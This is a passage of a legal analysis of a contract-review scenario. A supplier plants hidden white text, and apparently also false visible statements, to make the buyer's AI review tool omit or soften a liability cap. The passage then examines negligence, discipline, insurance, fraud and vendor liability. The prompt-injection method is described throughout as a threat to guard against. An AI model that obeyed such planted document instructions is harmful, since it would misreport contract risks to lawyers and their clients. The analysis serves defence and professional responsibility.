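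Next, the lawyer should stop relying on the report and find out who has already used it. If a colleague has copied its conclusions into a client memo, the memo will need correcting too. The lawyer can then run the AI review several times on the original document and several times on a copy without the white sentence. A consistent difference between the two sets of results would suggest that the sentence altered the review. If there is no difference, the sentence may have had no effect, or the new runs may have used a later model that resists text that misled the earlier one.

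When a document contains planted text, a person should reread the important clauses, including those the planted text doesn't mention. A supplier that hid one sentence about liability may also have put a scope claim about service levels in plain view.

The team should then check the same counterparty's other files, starting with earlier drafts of the supply contract. These may show when the sentence first appeared and whether the liability cap changed at the same time. The team should also check signed contracts and files from other companies that used the same law firm or template. In the United States, the lawyer should check local ethics rules before searching for hidden data. Some state bars have restricted searches of metadata in files from the other side, while the American Bar Association generally allows them.

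Before the client signs anything, the lawyer should tell them the exact text that was found, where it was, whether repeat runs changed the result, what the team has rechecked and what it still doesn't know. The lawyer shouldn't accuse the supplier of dishonesty without evidence of who added the text, since it could have come from an old template or an outside adviser. The client may want to confront the supplier, quietly correct the cap or walk away, and the lawyer shouldn't make that choice alone because each option has commercial consequences. If the contract is already signed, the client may also need separate advice, since the lawyer's reliance on the review could be in dispute.

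### Confidentiality and disclosure of the records

Several of these checks create new copies of a confidential contract. Using a second model from another company sends the contract to another recipient, and the client's agreement with the supplier may limit who can receive it. Nogacki points out that a counterparty's file contains the counterparty's secrets as well as the client's. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information, so a firm should decide before an emergency which tools are permitted. It can often avoid adding a recipient by using a second model from its existing vendor or running an open-weights model on its own computers.

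When reporting a problem to the vendor, the firm can usually put the planted sentence into a dummy contract and send that instead of the client's. If the dummy doesn't reproduce the problem, the firm can ask for the client's consent before sharing more.

Keeping good records can also conflict with promises to delete data. A confidentiality agreement may require the buyer to destroy the supplier's documents if the deal fails, so the firm should find out whether the agreement allows an archive copy for legal purposes. Some AI services advertise that they retain nothing, in which case the firm has to save the extracted text and output itself. Once a lawsuit is reasonably likely, a US litigant generally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material.

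Whether the firm must hand over the records depends on the country and on what each record contains. In the United States, sending the supplier's original file to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. Prompts, playbooks and reports that reveal legal advice have a stronger claim to attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection separately covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. It usually doesn't cover an ordinary contract review, but it may cover an investigation begun after someone finds white text.

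The buyer can weaken these protections by suing the supplier and claiming that hidden text misled its review. The supplier will then want to see the report, the prompt and what the lawyer did with them, and a court may decide that the buyer has put them in issue. The team should therefore store the original file, hash and extracted text separately from the lawyer's analysis, so the buyer can prove what was on page 31 without revealing its negotiating positions.

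## What the lawyer who relied on the review answers for

Suppose the buyer signs the supply contract after its lawyer forwards the AI report, which doesn't mention the liability cap. A year later the supplier fails to deliver, and the buyer discovers it can recover only one month's fees. The supplier planted the white text, but the buyer had hired the lawyer to find clauses like the cap. The buyer could sue the lawyer for negligence, complain to the lawyer's regulator, or both.

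### Discipline, court sanctions and negligence claims

Regulators, judges and clients apply different tests, so a lawyer can defeat a claim for damages and still face discipline.

| | Who starts it | What they must show | Must the client have lost money? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | The regulator, often after a complaint | The lawyer broke a rule of professional conduct | No | Training, reprimand, suspension or disbarment |
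| Court sanction | A judge or the opposing party | The lawyer filed something improper or misbehaved in a case | No | Training, fine, costs or loss of the case |
| Negligence claim | The client | The lawyer took less care than a reasonably competent lawyer, and this caused a loss | Yes | Damages |

A single badly handled matter can lead to discipline. Townsend's *Attorney Discipline Law Appellate Court Opinion* summarises a Connecticut case in which the disciplinary committee found a lawyer incompetent for leaving the client's business out of her lawsuit and offering no proof of her own losses. The lawyer appealed, arguing that the record lacked clear and convincing evidence of incompetence, but the appeal failed and the order to complete three hours of training stood.

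A negligence claim requires less proof, since the client only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. But it usually depends on expert witnesses who tell the court what competent lawyers do. Law360's *McCarter Atty Didn't Bungle $20M NY Deals, Conn. Court Told* reports that a defence expert in a Connecticut lawsuit over $20 million of loan deals testified that the lenders' law firm had not committed malpractice. There is little settled practice in AI contract review for an expert to describe, so the buyer and the lawyer could probably each find a credible expert to support their side.

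A court would not sanction the lawyer over the supply contract, because nobody filed anything, but it might in a lawsuit. Suppose planted text in an opponent's documents makes an AI tool overlook an email, and the lawyer then tells the court that no such email exists. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, a New York lawyer's signature certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that the filing's contentions are not frivolous. The judge would want to know how the lawyer had searched for the email.

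### The duties in Opinion 512

The American Bar Association publishes model conduct rules that most US states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and mostly covers the duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and supervision, along with fees. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) found little in it that was new.

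To be competent, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the AI tools they use, but they don't have to be experts. They must also keep up as the tools' risks change, according to Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties* (2024). Planted text is a good example, since few lawyers would have heard of it when the opinion came out.

How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't have to read them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible for ordinary errors, which a test on a sample can reveal. It works badly for planted text, because the test contracts may contain none, and accurate summaries of clean contracts don't show how the tool will handle one with hidden instructions.

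Under the duty of confidentiality, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting client information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. Planted text could also expose client information. The review tool has the buyer's playbook, which may include the buyer's fallback positions, and a planted instruction could try to make the tool copy those positions into a comment in the redline. If this worked, the lawyer would then send them to the supplier. Reading every comment before returning the draft is an easy precaution.

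Clients can also lose confidentiality through their own use of AI. Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026*, describe *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect what a defendant had typed into a consumer AI tool, including information from his own lawyers. A buyer who pastes its lawyer's report into a consumer chatbot for a second opinion runs a similar risk, so the lawyer should warn against it.

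The duty of communication requires the lawyer to consult the client when the AI's output will influence a significant decision, which could well include signing a 40-page supply contract. The lawyer doesn't have to disclose every use of AI. ABA Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error, so a lawyer who discovers the white text after the buyer has signed can't correct the file without telling the client.

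State bars have since published their own guidance. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use*, Formal Opinion 2026-01, applies existing duties to both small and large firms and creates no new ones. California replaced its 2023 guidance with the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers AI agents. According to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026), the new guidance emphasises that a competent lawyer "must still read and reason". That sounds stricter than the ABA's example, though it leaves open whether the lawyer must read the whole contract or only the most important parts.

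Courts and law firms have explicitly warned about planted text. The UK Judiciary's October 2025 guidance mentions white text but is addressed to judges, and Brazil's National Council of Justice wrote its instructions for courts. Neither binds the buyer's lawyer, but both could help an expert witness show that the risk was publicly known.

### Rules written for invented citations

Connecticut's Practice Book section 4-9, which took effect in June 2026, requires anyone who uses generative AI to write or edit a court filing to verify "all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI". The filer alone is responsible, and court staff don't have to check. Mealey's reports that the rule's definition of AI names CoCounsel, Harvey and Ironclad, all of which lawyers can use to review contracts. But the duty to verify applies only when such a tool helps produce a court filing.

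Under another, broader part of the rule, everyone who files a document represents that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply with their professional duties on the "use of or reliance on" generative AI. A lawyer who answers a motion after reading only an AI summary of it has relied on AI, even if they wrote the whole answer themselves. This part could therefore apply to a lawyer misled by planted text, but it requires only that the lawyer made a good faith, diligent effort, even if that effort failed.

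*Tov Realty v. Suarez*, which began as an eviction case, shows that Connecticut courts will punish a lawyer who did not mean to deceive anyone. The lawyer told the state's Supreme Court at a hearing in July that he had researched and drafted the documents himself and checked the citations. He then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT. Read (2026) reports in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* that the firm wanted help with formatting, repetition and word limits. ChatGPT also added and altered citations, which the lawyer missed and students at Yale Law School noticed.

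The court found seven errors caused by negligence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*. By August 21 it had ordered the lawyer to complete six hours of training, three of them on generative AI. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), relaying the *Hartford Courant*, adds that the lawyer and his firm each had to donate $1,000 to an organisation that trains lawyers in AI.

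Like the buyer's lawyer, the lawyer in *Tov Realty* did not know that software had changed the work. But he had both versions of the brief, and comparing them would have shown every change within minutes. The buyer's lawyer has no unaltered AI report to compare with the altered one.

In *United States v. Seltzer* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut and New York held that a judge using inherent powers must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer for their advocacy. Negligence can be enough to sanction a lawyer for failing in other duties as an officer of the court. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* reports that a federal judge fined a lawyer in August 2026 over two error-filled motions. The judge found "subjective bad faith" even though the lawyer had expressed remorse.

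England's main decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a junior barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, in which 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. It compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It could have started contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to.

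These rules work well for invented citations because a lawyer can look up every citation in a brief. The result is usually clear, and the opponent and the judge can repeat the check. But if an AI review omits a liability cap, the lawyer has no entry to look up, and if it softens a risk rating, there is no authoritative source to compare the rating with.

A planted statement can even pass the check when it is in plain view. Suppose a visible sentence in the draft falsely says that both legal teams have already agreed on the cap. The AI reports that the cap is settled and cites the sentence. The lawyer finds the sentence on the page and has verified the output, although the teams never agreed. A duty to verify output assumes that the source is reliable. That is usually true of a judge's published opinion, but it may not be true of a counterparty's draft.

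### Whether a deceived lawyer should answer

The case for holding the lawyer responsible is that only the lawyer promised to look after the buyer's interests. The lawyer also chose the tool, decided how much of its work to check and charged for the result. If the lawyer could blame the software, the buyer would bear the loss from decisions it neither saw nor took part in.

Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect results. A lawyer who takes sensible precautions but is fooled by a clever deception has not necessarily done anything wrong, and the person who planted the hidden instructions is more to blame.

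English courts have occasionally made a law firm cover a client's loss even though the firm was not negligent. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), a fraudster posed as the owner of a London house, sold it for £1.1 million and disappeared with the money. The buyer's solicitors had to repay the money because they had held it on trust and released it without a genuine sale. The court took into account that the firm was insured and that the buyer could not easily bear the loss. A contract review involves no trust money, so the buyer of the supplies would still have to prove negligence.

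The best way to reconcile the two arguments is to ask what checks the lawyer should have made for ordinary errors. AI tools miss clauses even when a document contains no hidden instructions, and a competent lawyer has to allow for this. If the checks for ordinary errors would also have exposed the cap, the deception does not excuse the lawyer for skipping them.

A lawyer who forwards the report without checking it therefore has almost no defence. Any commercial lawyer would look for the cap, and the buyer's playbook listed it. The lawyer would have made the same mistake if the model had overlooked page 31.

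Screening alone gives the lawyer only limited protection. If the software flags the white text and the lawyer ignores the warning, the lawyer looks worse than one who never screened, because they knew of a specific danger. If the supplier instead put the sentence in black type and the screening found nothing, the lawyer can at least show that they took planted text seriously. But a clean scan doesn't show that the report covers every important clause. The lawyer would probably still be negligent for advising on the contract without looking at its liability terms. A regulator might be more lenient, since the lawyer made some effort to understand the tool's risks.

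With screening and a playbook table, the lawyer should find the liability cap no matter how the supplier planted the text, because the table has a row for liability. If they overlook or misread that row, they are responsible for the mistake.

A careful lawyer is more likely to be deceived about something the playbook doesn't cover. Suppose an annex forbids the buyer from using other suppliers, and a visible sentence falsely states that a side letter has cancelled this restriction. The screening finds nothing, the table has no row for exclusivity, and the AI leaves the restriction out of its report. The lawyer has a respectable defence, particularly if the client had agreed to a cheaper review limited to the playbook. The buyer's expert would reply that a competent lawyer who sees a side letter mentioned asks for a copy, and that listing the clauses the table didn't cite would have led the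 lawyer to the annex. A court could reasonably decide either way.

### What the buyer could recover

The buyer has to prove both that the lawyer was careless and that better advice would have left it better off. Suppose the supplier's fees are $50,000 a month and its failure costs the buyer $900,000. The buyer recovers $50,000 under the actual cap. It would have recovered $600,000 under the playbook's cap of twelve months' fees, so the missed clause may have cost it $550,000.

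But the supplier might have refused to raise the cap. In many US states, the buyer must show that it would more likely than not have obtained the better terms, and it then recovers the whole loss. In England, since *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the buyer must prove that it would have asked for better terms, and it then receives damages in proportion to the chance that the supplier would have agreed.

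| Chance that the supplier would have agreed | Many US states | England |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $220,000 |
| 60% | $550,000 | $330,000 |

The table leaves out a compromise at, say, six months' fees, and the possibility that the buyer would have walked away. Either side could use the planted text in this argument. A supplier that hid an instruction probably cared a great deal about its cap, so it would have been less likely to give way. But a buyer who had learned of the trick might have refused to sign.

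### Whether reasonable care now includes screening

A court judges a lawyer by what competent lawyers knew at the time of the review. In January 2026, most would not have thought to look for instructions hidden in white text. After the Brazilian fine in May and the sanction against Elliott in August, it became harder to excuse a lawyer for not knowing about the risk.

Lawyers writing about these cases differ in how firmly they advise checking for hidden text. Holland & Hart recommends that every litigator's checklist include an inspection for invisible text. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, suggests only that lawyers may want to confirm that white space is actually blank. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, warn that using AI on outside documents without safeguards could breach the duties of competence and supervision. LawFuel's *Is This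 Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) extends the concern to contract review and due diligence. These articles are good evidence that the risk was public knowledge, but they don't show that most firms now screen documents.

Courts have also begun to expect lawyers to catch errors in an opponent's filings. Ward cites *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), in which a federal appeals court wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch AI errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) raises the question of whether diligence and competence require a lawyer to find such misstatements and tell the court. Looking for hidden text would be a further step, because reading a brief can reveal a false citation but not white text.

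Even if few firms screen, a court could still require it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

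B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm.

For the supply contract, L is $550,000. P is unknown, but suppose one contract in 1,000 contains hidden text, one in ten of those texts alters the review, the lawyer would otherwise miss half of the alterations, and one missed cap in 20 leads to a loss. P is then 1 in 400,000, so a scan that always finds hidden text is worth about $1.38 per contract. An automatic formatting check that costs a few cents passes Hand's test. Five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs $25 and fails it. If the possible loss were $50 million, the scan would be worth $125, and the lawyer's five minutes would pass too.

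The invented probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Still, the calculation supports a modest standard under which firms run a cheap automatic check on every outside file and a lawyer personally looks at the most valuable ones. It is much harder to argue that reasonable care requires a guard that screens visible text, since most guards that Heimann and colleagues tested on contracts either missed planted instructions or flagged far too many clean documents.

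### Partner, junior, in-house team and firm

Suppose a junior lawyer runs the tool, reads only the tab that lists issues and gives the report to a partner, who sends it to the buyer. Under the ABA's model rules, the partner must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise follow the conduct rules. D.C. Bar Opinion 388 applies this duty to the use of AI by other lawyers and by nonlawyers. A partner who never asked how the junior had checked the report would struggle to show such efforts.

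The junior is responsible too. The model rules protect a junior who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to a debatable question, but not a junior who acts only because the partner wanted it. Blame would shift towards the firm's managers if they had allowed 20 minutes per contract and provided no training. The court in *Ayinde* similarly told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure that lawyers comply.

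In a negligence claim, the firm normally pays for its employees' mistakes, so the buyer doesn't need to work out which lawyer was most at fault. The firm in *Tov Realty* began having more than one attorney review documents after the errors in that case, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*. This would help with the supply contract only if the second lawyer read the contract itself, because two people reading the same AI report would both miss the cap.

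In-house lawyers must follow conduct rules too, but their client is their employer, which is more likely to discipline or dismiss them than to sue. Responsibility is harder to assign when the work is divided. If the buyer's in-house team runs the AI tool and asks an outside firm to advise on three flagged clauses, the firm is mainly responsible for those three, though it should still mention any obvious danger it comes across. But if the buyer sends the whole contract and asks whether it is safe to sign, the firm can't excuse itself by pointing to the in-house team's list. The engagement letter should therefore state who ran the tool and who is reading the clauses it didn't flag.

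### What insurance covers

There is little evidence on malpractice insurers. *California*, a page on the anonymous tracking site Legal AI Governance, reports that insurers in the state are beginning to ask about AI governance when firms renew their policies. The site is not very dependable, since its Connecticut page still omits that state's court rule on AI.

Bush and Gray describe similar questions from cyber insurers, which may exclude AI incidents if a firm has no documented risk assessment. But cyber policies mainly cover events such as data breaches. A report that omits a liability cap is bad legal advice, for which a firm would normally claim under its malpractice policy.

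If a malpractice insurer excluded claims related to AI, the exclusion could affect old work. US malpractice policies generally cover claims that clients make during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If the lawyer reviewed the supply contract in 2026 and the buyer sues in 2029, the 2029 policy applies. If the insurer added the exclusion at the 2028 renewal and kept it in 2029, the lawyer could be uninsured for a review that the 2026 policy would have covered. The lawyer could argue that the loss came from failing to read clause 18.2 rather than from using AI, but a broadly worded exclusion might apply to both.

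Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection. Their regulator requires firms to buy insurance on minimum terms, which cover civil liability from legal practice and allow only a fixed list of exclusions. This makes it hard for insurers to refuse a claim on the ground that a solicitor used AI.

A lawyer who discovers the white text should notify the insurer promptly, because late notice can put the cover at risk. Many policies also forbid the lawyer to admit liability without the insurer's consent, while professional duties require the lawyer to be candid with the client, here the buyer. The lawyer can usually meet both obligations by telling the buyer what happened on page 31 and advising it to consult another lawyer, without giving an opinion on who was at fault.

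## What the planter and the software supplier answer for

The buyer signed the supply contract after its lawyer forwarded an AI report that left out the liability cap. When the supplier failed to deliver, the buyer could recover only $50,000 instead of the $600,000 it could have recovered under its playbook's terms. The lawyer may owe the buyer the difference for negligence. The buyer may also have a claim against the supplier for planting the white text. The vendor, which sold the AI tool, may have to contribute too.

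### Fraud, reformation and the duty to read

A misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone to enter a contract. It is fraud if the person who made it knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. The victim can usually claim damages or rescind (undo) the contract. A court can sometimes reform the contract instead, rewriting the text to match what the parties agreed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *216. Reformation* explains that this remedy is available when one party's fraud and the other's mistake have left a written contract that doesn't express their agreement.

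The supplier would reply that the buyer had a duty to read. Someone who signs a contract is normally bound by it even if they never read it, and clause 18.2 was in ordinary black type.

The closest older case is the Sixth Circuit's *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (1985). John Hand, a lawyer, lost his job at the retailer Dayton-Hudson in 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up all claims against it. Hand retyped the release on the same model of typewriter, with the same headings, paragraphs and punctuation, but added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. At a meeting, a company official signed his version without noticing the change. Hand later sued on both claims.

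Applying Michigan law, the court found that Hand committed fraud by not mentioning the changes. The duty to read did not protect him, because it doesn't apply when "some stratagem, trick, or artifice" caused the failure to read. The court restored the original wording of the release, which barred his claims.

The buyer could argue that the white text was the same kind of trick, since it was meant to keep the buyer's lawyer from noticing clause 18.2. But Hand changed the words that the company signed, while the supplier left the signed words alone and tried to change only what the buyer understood them to mean. Dayton-Hudson's official also had a good reason not to read the release, because he thought he had seen it before. The buyer's lawyer had no such reason, because the 40-page draft was new and nobody on the buyer's side had read it.

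This difference matters most for reformation. In *Hand*, the court could restore the company's original release. Here, the buyer's playbook says twelve months, but the supplier never agreed to the playbook and may never have seen it, so a court that wrote twelve months into clause 18.2 would be making a new bargain. Even in *Hand*, one of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed reformation, though he agreed with the result. The buyer's case would be much stronger if both sides had agreed on twelve months by email and the supplier had then sent a contract that said one month.

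Rescission would be difficult after a year of deliveries because the buyer can't easily return goods it has used, so damages for fraud are the most useful remedy. The one-month cap probably wouldn't limit them, since English law doesn't let a party exclude liability for its own fraud and many US states have similar rules. The buyer could claim the $550,000 it lost by not having the higher cap. If it can prove that it would have hired a reliable competitor at the same price, the claim could rise to $850,000, its entire unrecovered loss.

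### Whether deceiving the tool is deceiving the buyer

The supplier would also say that it never told the buyer anything false, because it addressed the white text to software. In his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Nogacki compares an AI review tool to an interpreter who translates legal language into plain speech, and he argues that anyone who deceives the other side's interpreter is also deceiving the other side.

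He relies on section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. It covers a fraudulent misrepresentation made to a third person when the maker "intends or has reason to expect" that its substance will reach the victim and influence their conduct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1906. Misrepresentations Made to Persons Other Than the Plaintiff*, a model jury instruction, calls this indirect deception. "Reason to expect" can cover people unknown to the maker, as the California case *Geernaert v. Mitchell* illustrates. The court discussed an earlier fraud claim that had failed because the defendant could not have intended unknown third parties to rely on his concealment. It thought the claim would have been decided differently under section 533. A supplier therefore needn't know which tool the buyer uses or who will read its report.

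But Section 533 refers to a third person, and a language model isn't one. An English case from 2007, *Renault v FleetPro*, helps fill this gap. Renault gave airline pilots a discount on new cars. According to Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, a dealer ordered 217 cars under the scheme, but only three were for eligible customers. An assistant at Renault typed the orders into a computer, which applied the discount. The judge held that a person can commit fraud by lying to a machine that acts for the victim, provided the machine would have processed the correct information differently.

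Renault still lost the case because it had made a profit on every car and couldn't prove a loss. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) notes that the ruling on machines is therefore not strictly a precedent.

If the AI tool's log shows that it detected the white text but didn't alert the lawyer, the supplier might argue that the buyer's own tool had found the trick. The judge in *Renault* also approved a 1914 ruling that a fraudster can't escape liability by showing that the victim's agent knew the truth. If that applies to human agents, a log entry that nobody read is probably no better a defence.

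The bigger difficulty is finding a false statement. The dealer's order codes falsely indicated that the customer was a pilot, but an instruction to treat a cap as standard is neither true nor false. The buyer could instead argue that the supplier caused the report to misdescribe the contract. It could also argue concealment, since the Sixth Circuit explains that Michigan law treats suppressing facts as fraud when the circumstances create a duty to disclose them. A supplier normally has no duty to point out its own tough terms, but it is much easier to argue that it had a duty to disclose an instruction it had hidden in the file.

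A false scope claim avoids this problem. A sentence stating that both legal teams have approved the cap is a statement of fact, which is true or false no matter who reads it. The law of fraud may therefore fit a false statement in visible text better than an instruction hidden in white text.

The planter may also reply that every operative word was there to be read. How well that works depends on how much care the law expects of victims. In England, someone who lies to obtain a contract can't defend themselves by saying that the other side could have found out the truth. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor bought a share in a practice without properly examining papers that would have exposed the seller's claims about its income, and the court still let him out of the deal. US courts are less consistent. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), a law review article on fraud, criticises courts for replacing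 the older test of justifiable reliance with one of reasonable reliance, which lets a fraudster escape by persuading the court that a reasonable person would not have been fooled.

A commercial buyer with a lawyer would struggle under the stricter test, because a reasonable lawyer reads the liability clause. The buyer would have a fair chance against a supplier that used hidden text under the older test. Nogacki's argument is therefore sound in principle for white text, but no court has yet applied section 533 or *Renault* to a manipulated AI review.

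A related doctrine, fraud in the inception, covers people who are deceived about what kind of document they are signing. Cherry, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, proposes using it against overreaching online terms, such as those Disney relied on when it tried to send a wrongful death claim to arbitration because the victim's husband had once taken a free trial of Disney+. The doctrine would not help this buyer, who knew it was signing a supply contract.

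### Professional rules and slanted wording

If a lawyer planted the text, the buyer can complain to that lawyer's regulator without proving any loss. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from making false statements of material fact to third persons while representing a client. Nogacki points out that, under the official comment, partly true but misleading statements can count as false. Rule 8.4(c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, so it covers a hidden instruction even if it contains no false statement. These rules apply in negotiations as well as in court, where judges in Connecticut and Brazil have punished hidden text.

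They don't apply to a sales manager. Bush and Gray note that non-lawyers may still face claims for fraud, unfair competition or improper access to a computer. In *Renault*, the judge also held that the dealer's director could not rely on his company to avoid personal liability, because he had made the false statements himself. A manager who typed the white text could be personally liable in the same way.

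Slanted wording in plain view is much harder to deal with. If clause 18.2 calls the cap a balanced allocation of risk, that is an opinion, and lawyers are generally free to praise their client's terms. Nogacki would distinguish letting the other side's tool misread a contract through its own weakness from writing the contract so that the tool must misread it. That moral distinction is reasonable, but a court could rarely apply it because the contract's wording would be the same in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as messages about testing phrases on an AI tool, could show which had happened.

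A similar problem arose in *Holbeck v. Williamson* (1931), one of the cases the Sixth Circuit relied on in *Hand*. A landowner promised to pay "the 1928 land tax", choosing those words to leave out a highway tax that the other party didn't know about. The words were true and visible, but the *Holbeck* court held him to the broader promise because he knew what the other party believed and had deliberately encouraged the mistake.

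The supplier usually wouldn't know what the buyer believed, since it never sees the AI report. But if the buyer's lawyer had written to say they were pleased with the usual twelve-month cap, and the supplier had said nothing, *Holbeck* would be a strong precedent for the buyer.

Nogacki also suggests unconscionability, the doctrine that lets US courts refuse to enforce very unfair terms. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives courts this power for sales of goods. Courts look at surprise and pressure during the negotiation and at the harshness of the term itself, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Nogacki argues that exploiting a flaw in the other side's reading tool is literally surprise. However, US courts seldom apply the doctrine to protect a business that had its own lawyer, and a one-month cap is harsh but not extraordinary.

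Civil-law countries may offer more remedies. The Polish Civil Code, for example, lets a party escape a contract induced by fraud and makes a party liable for negotiating contrary to good customs. According to Nogacki, nobody has yet applied these provisions to a manipulated AI tool.

It is probably right that a true but flattering description creates no liability. Otherwise, a buyer who regretted a deal could blame almost any recital. But the buyer can sue over a false statement of fact, whether a person or a model read it first.

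### What the buyer must prove

The buyer has to connect the white text to the supplier, then to the report, and finally to its own loss.

| The buyer must prove that | Useful evidence | The supplier's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier inserted the text | Earlier drafts, revision history, covering emails | It came from an old template or an outside adviser |
| The supplier meant to mislead | Messages about AI review, or a lower cap that first appeared in the same draft | It was a test, a joke or a leftover note |
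| The text changed the review | Repeat runs with and without the text | The tool missed the cap by itself |
| The buyer relied on the review | The lawyer's emails and the time at which they opened the report | The lawyer had read clause 18.2 anyway |
| The buyer lost money as a result | Higher caps that the supplier accepted from other customers | It would never have agreed to twelve months |

Not all hidden text is suspicious. Scans and accessible documents contain it, and electronic signature software often finds the place to sign by looking for a short code that the drafter typed in white. These kinds of hidden text don't include instructions to an AI system about what to conclude on, for example, a liability cap.

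The Brazilian judicial centre CIJMG calls the planting of hidden commands inherently deliberate. That is fair to say of whoever first wrote the command, since an order to an AI reviewer isn't written by accident, but the company that sent the file may not have written it. A supplier may have copied its standard terms from a trade association or inherited them from a law firm it no longer uses. If the same command appears in every contract the supplier has sent since 2024, it probably came with the template. Somebody probably added it for this deal if it first appeared in the third draft, on the same day that the cap fell from twelve months to one.

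A leftover drafting note is harder to assess, but its position and content may help. A note to check the cap with finance looks like a genuine leftover, but an instruction for automated tools to skip the cap has no obvious use for a human colleague.

An inherited template isn't a complete defence. Under the Michigan test in *Hand*, a false statement made with reckless disregard for the truth is also fraud. A supplier that learned about the sentence from another customer and kept sending it would find it hard to claim innocence.

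The buyer may be able to prove that the white text affected the review by running the tool on the contract with and without it, if the buyer's lawyer has kept the necessary records. English courts may welcome such tests. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects expert evidence, including simulations that compare different inputs, to help prove causation. The taskforce also says courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records made the facts uncertain. The buyer could use this rule against the vendor or the buyer's own lawyer, but hardly against the supplier, which never held the records of the review.

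If the lawyer never opened the AI report, or read clause 18.2 and thought one month was acceptable, there was no reliance and the white text did no harm.

The buyer can sue both the supplier and the lawyer without contradicting itself. It can argue that the supplier tricked its lawyer and that a competent lawyer would not have been tricked, because fraudsters are liable to careless victims as well as careful ones.

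Even a promising case can be worth much less than the loss. Suppose the buyer has an 80 percent chance of proving each of the five points in the table, and the chances are independent. It then has a 33 percent chance of proving them all, so a claim for $550,000 is worth about $180,000 before legal costs. In practice the points overlap, and one email in which a manager boasts about fooling the buyer's AI would be strong evidence for the first three. Many US states require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, a higher standard than for negligence.

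### What the vendor promises

The vendor's tool gave the lawyer a bad report, though the vendor didn't plant the text. The lawyer's firm normally has the contract with the vendor, so the firm would bring any claim under it.

Business software usually comes on terms that favour the vendor. In a typical contract, the vendor promises that the software will work broadly as its documentation describes, but doesn't guarantee accurate output and requires the customer to check it. The contract usually caps the vendor's liability at the fees for the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits. Any indemnity, which is a promise to cover the customer's losses from certain claims, tends to concern intellectual property. It covers the firm if somebody sues because the software infringes a copyright, but not if a client sues because a report omitted a clause. Large firms often negotiate changes, so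 the signed agreement matters more than the terms on the vendor's website.

If the firm pays $30,000 a year for the tool, a cap of this kind covers about 5 percent of the buyer's $550,000 loss. The firm would then have accepted a similar clause from its vendor to the one the buyer accepted from its supplier.

A specific sales claim may give the firm a stronger case against the supplier. The Solicitors Journal's *Car-Wizard v Vixen Surface Treatments* describes an English case of March 2026 in which a repair business bought a lathe after a sales manager assured it that the machine could restore a whole wheel. The seller also described the lathe as new, although it was second-hand. The court found for the repair business and also dealt with the limits on exemption clauses between businesses. An email in which a supplier says its tool removes all white text is therefore worth keeping. If that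 statement was false, a general disclaimer of accuracy might not protect the supplier, because English courts enforce an exclusion of liability for misrepresentation only if the exclusion is reasonable.

### Whether the vendor owes a duty without a contract

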